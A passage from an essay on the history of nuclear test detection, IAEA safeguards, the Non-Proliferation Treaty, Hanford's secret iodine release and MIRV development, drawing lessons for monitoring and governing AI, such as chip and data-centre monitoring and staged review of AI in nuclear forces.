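Detection nevertheless had lasting benefits. It made the 1963 ban on open-air tests possible. A later treaty against all tests has never come into force, but its monitoring network has detected all six of North Korea's. The closest proposals for AI would monitor chips and data centres. The timing of the 1947 order suggests that such monitoring should start early. American analysts had predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, so the air force would probably have missed the 1949 test if it had waited until one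 seemed near.

### Safeguards and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957. It grew out of Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, under which the United States shared civil nuclear technology with other countries. Vermeer notes that the programme probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, but also produced many of the tools that later limited that spread.

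The United States and the Soviet Union began serious talks on a non-proliferation treaty in 1965 and opened it for signature in 1968. Under the treaty, members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors check the material against records and use seals and cameras to see whether anyone has moved it. They aim to discover a diversion in time for other countries to respond.

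The method works well for objects that inspectors can count, such as fuel rods, and less well for liquids and powders. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 per cent. As much as 80 kilograms could be missing without showing up in the accounts. The agency treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb, so the missing plutonium could be enough for ten.

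Carl Robichaud writes in Asterisk that the early Non-Proliferation Treaty was "more signal than barrier". France and China stayed out, as did several countries with weapons programmes. India's nuclear test in 1974 frightened governments into doing more. Supplier countries listed equipment they would export only under inspection, and membership of the treaty rose from 46 countries to 91 by 1975. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency then wrote stricter rules, the Additional Protocol, which give inspectors more information and access. They apply only to countries that accept them, and about 140 had done so by 2023.

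After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten countries that might build the bomb next. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built one since then, and South Africa gave its weapons up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit the spread, but so did American and Soviet pressure on allies and the threat of sanctions. The treaty also leaves a large gap, because a member may legally enrich uranium until it is close to having a bomb and may withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

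OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. Robichaud answers that the IAEA can do its job because people agree on what a safe reactor is and which activities could lead to a bomb, and there is no such agreement about AI. He draws a more modest lesson, that governments can strengthen weak rules after a warning. This took about thirty years for the nuclear rules, and governments would have to strengthen any AI rules much faster.

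### Secrecy and programmes that were hard to stop

Governments had an obvious reason to keep bomb designs secret, but secrecy about harm mostly protected officials from criticism. In December 1949 the Hanford plutonium plant deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine over Washington State, as part of an experiment related to detecting Soviet plutonium plants. That was several hundred times what escaped in the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident. People living downwind learned of the experiment only in 1986, so for 37 years they could not object to it or ask their doctors about it. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge counted secrecy rules among the reasons experts' mistakes go uncorrected.

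He also thought competition narrows the options people consider, because rivals try to do the same thing better instead of asking whether to do it. Missiles with several separately aimed warheads, known as MIRVs, are a good example. According to *The Origin of MIRV*, the idea arose between 1960 and 1964, and the United States deployed the first such missiles in 1970. The Soviet Union followed in 1975.

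MIRVs made a first strike more tempting. If two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and it takes two warheads to destroy a missile, an attacker would use up his whole force destroying half of the other side's. With three warheads per missile, he could aim two at each of the 1,000 enemy missiles using only 667 of his own, and keep 333 in reserve.

The best time to stop MIRVs was before the first American flight test in August 1968. A ban on testing would have been fairly easy to check, because each side could watch the other's missiles in flight. After the tests, satellites could still count missile silos but could not show how many warheads each missile carried. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend such weapons, and the Pentagon began deploying them two months later. A main reason for building them was to overwhelm Soviet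 missile defences, but the programme continued after the 1972 treaty restricted those defences. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully".

Officials chose to fund MIRVs every year and could have stopped, but each year more money, jobs and war plans depended on the programme. The Federation of American Scientists wants to prevent a similar drift with AI in nuclear forces, where an agency could introduce a tool for maintenance or planning that gradually starts to influence launch decisions. The Federation proposes requiring a new review, new tests and new permission for each move to a riskier use.
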